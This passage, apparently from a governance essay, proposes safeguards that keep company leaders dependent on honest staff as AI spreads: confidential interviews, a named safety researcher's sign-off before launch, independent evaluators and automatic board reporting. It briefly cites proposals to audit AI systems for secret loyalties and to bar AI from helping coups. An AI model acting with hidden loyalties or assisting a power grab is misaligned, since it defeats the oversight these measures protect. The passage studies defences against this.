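A company that wanted honest answers could hire a university to interview employees, let them edit their transcripts, and agree never to see the originals. The university would report a problem only after several people had mentioned it or after testing it independently, so a fault known to one person might have to wait for a test. The chief executive could not ask follow-up questions directly, but the university could relay them to the employee through the same system, so getting answers need not take long.

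### Keeping leaders dependent on honest people

If AI removes a leader's practical need for honest subordinates, rules can create a legal or organizational one. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing access to powerful systems among several bodies, and setting rules against AI systems helping with coups. Three narrower rules would suit a company about to launch a product.

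One safeguard is to bar a company from launching a model until a named safety researcher has signed a statement that she has seen the test results and knows of no serious unreported fault. An AI agent could prepare the statement but not sign it. This works only if the executive can't replace the researcher. If half of all qualified people would refuse to sign for a faulty model, an executive who could try four of them would find a willing one 94% of the time. Appointing her for a fixed term would prevent that, but it would also make a careless or obstructive signer hard to remove, so the board would need a way to overrule her in writing.

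Outside evaluators with their own access would give the leader less control over what others learn. They would need permission to run tests and read logs without asking the leader each time, under a contract the leader couldn't cancel after a bad result. Evaluators who depend on staff to tell them where to look put those staff at risk, so direct access protects staff too. But direct access also creates another way for secrets to leak, which is a good reason to limit what evaluators may copy.

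Copying safety reports to the board would make it harder for an executive to hide them. The copy should go out automatically when the report arrives, before anyone can soften the wording. AI could help by sending every failed test to the directors without a manager's approval. But directors who received thousands of results would read few of them, and directors the executive had chosen might do nothing. The company could require the directors to respond to serious results before launch.

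These rules can restore some of the deterrence that the reputation condition loses. With *V* at 0.2, the patient leader's limit is 1.8, so retaliation worth 3 exceeds it by 1.2. If there is a 40% chance that removing the researcher would lead the board to halt the launch, the leader must stand to lose at least 3 from the halt to be deterred. The rule also has to withstand the leader's attempts to change it. If a company waits to adopt the rule until AI has replaced most of its staff, fewer people will be left who can insist on it.
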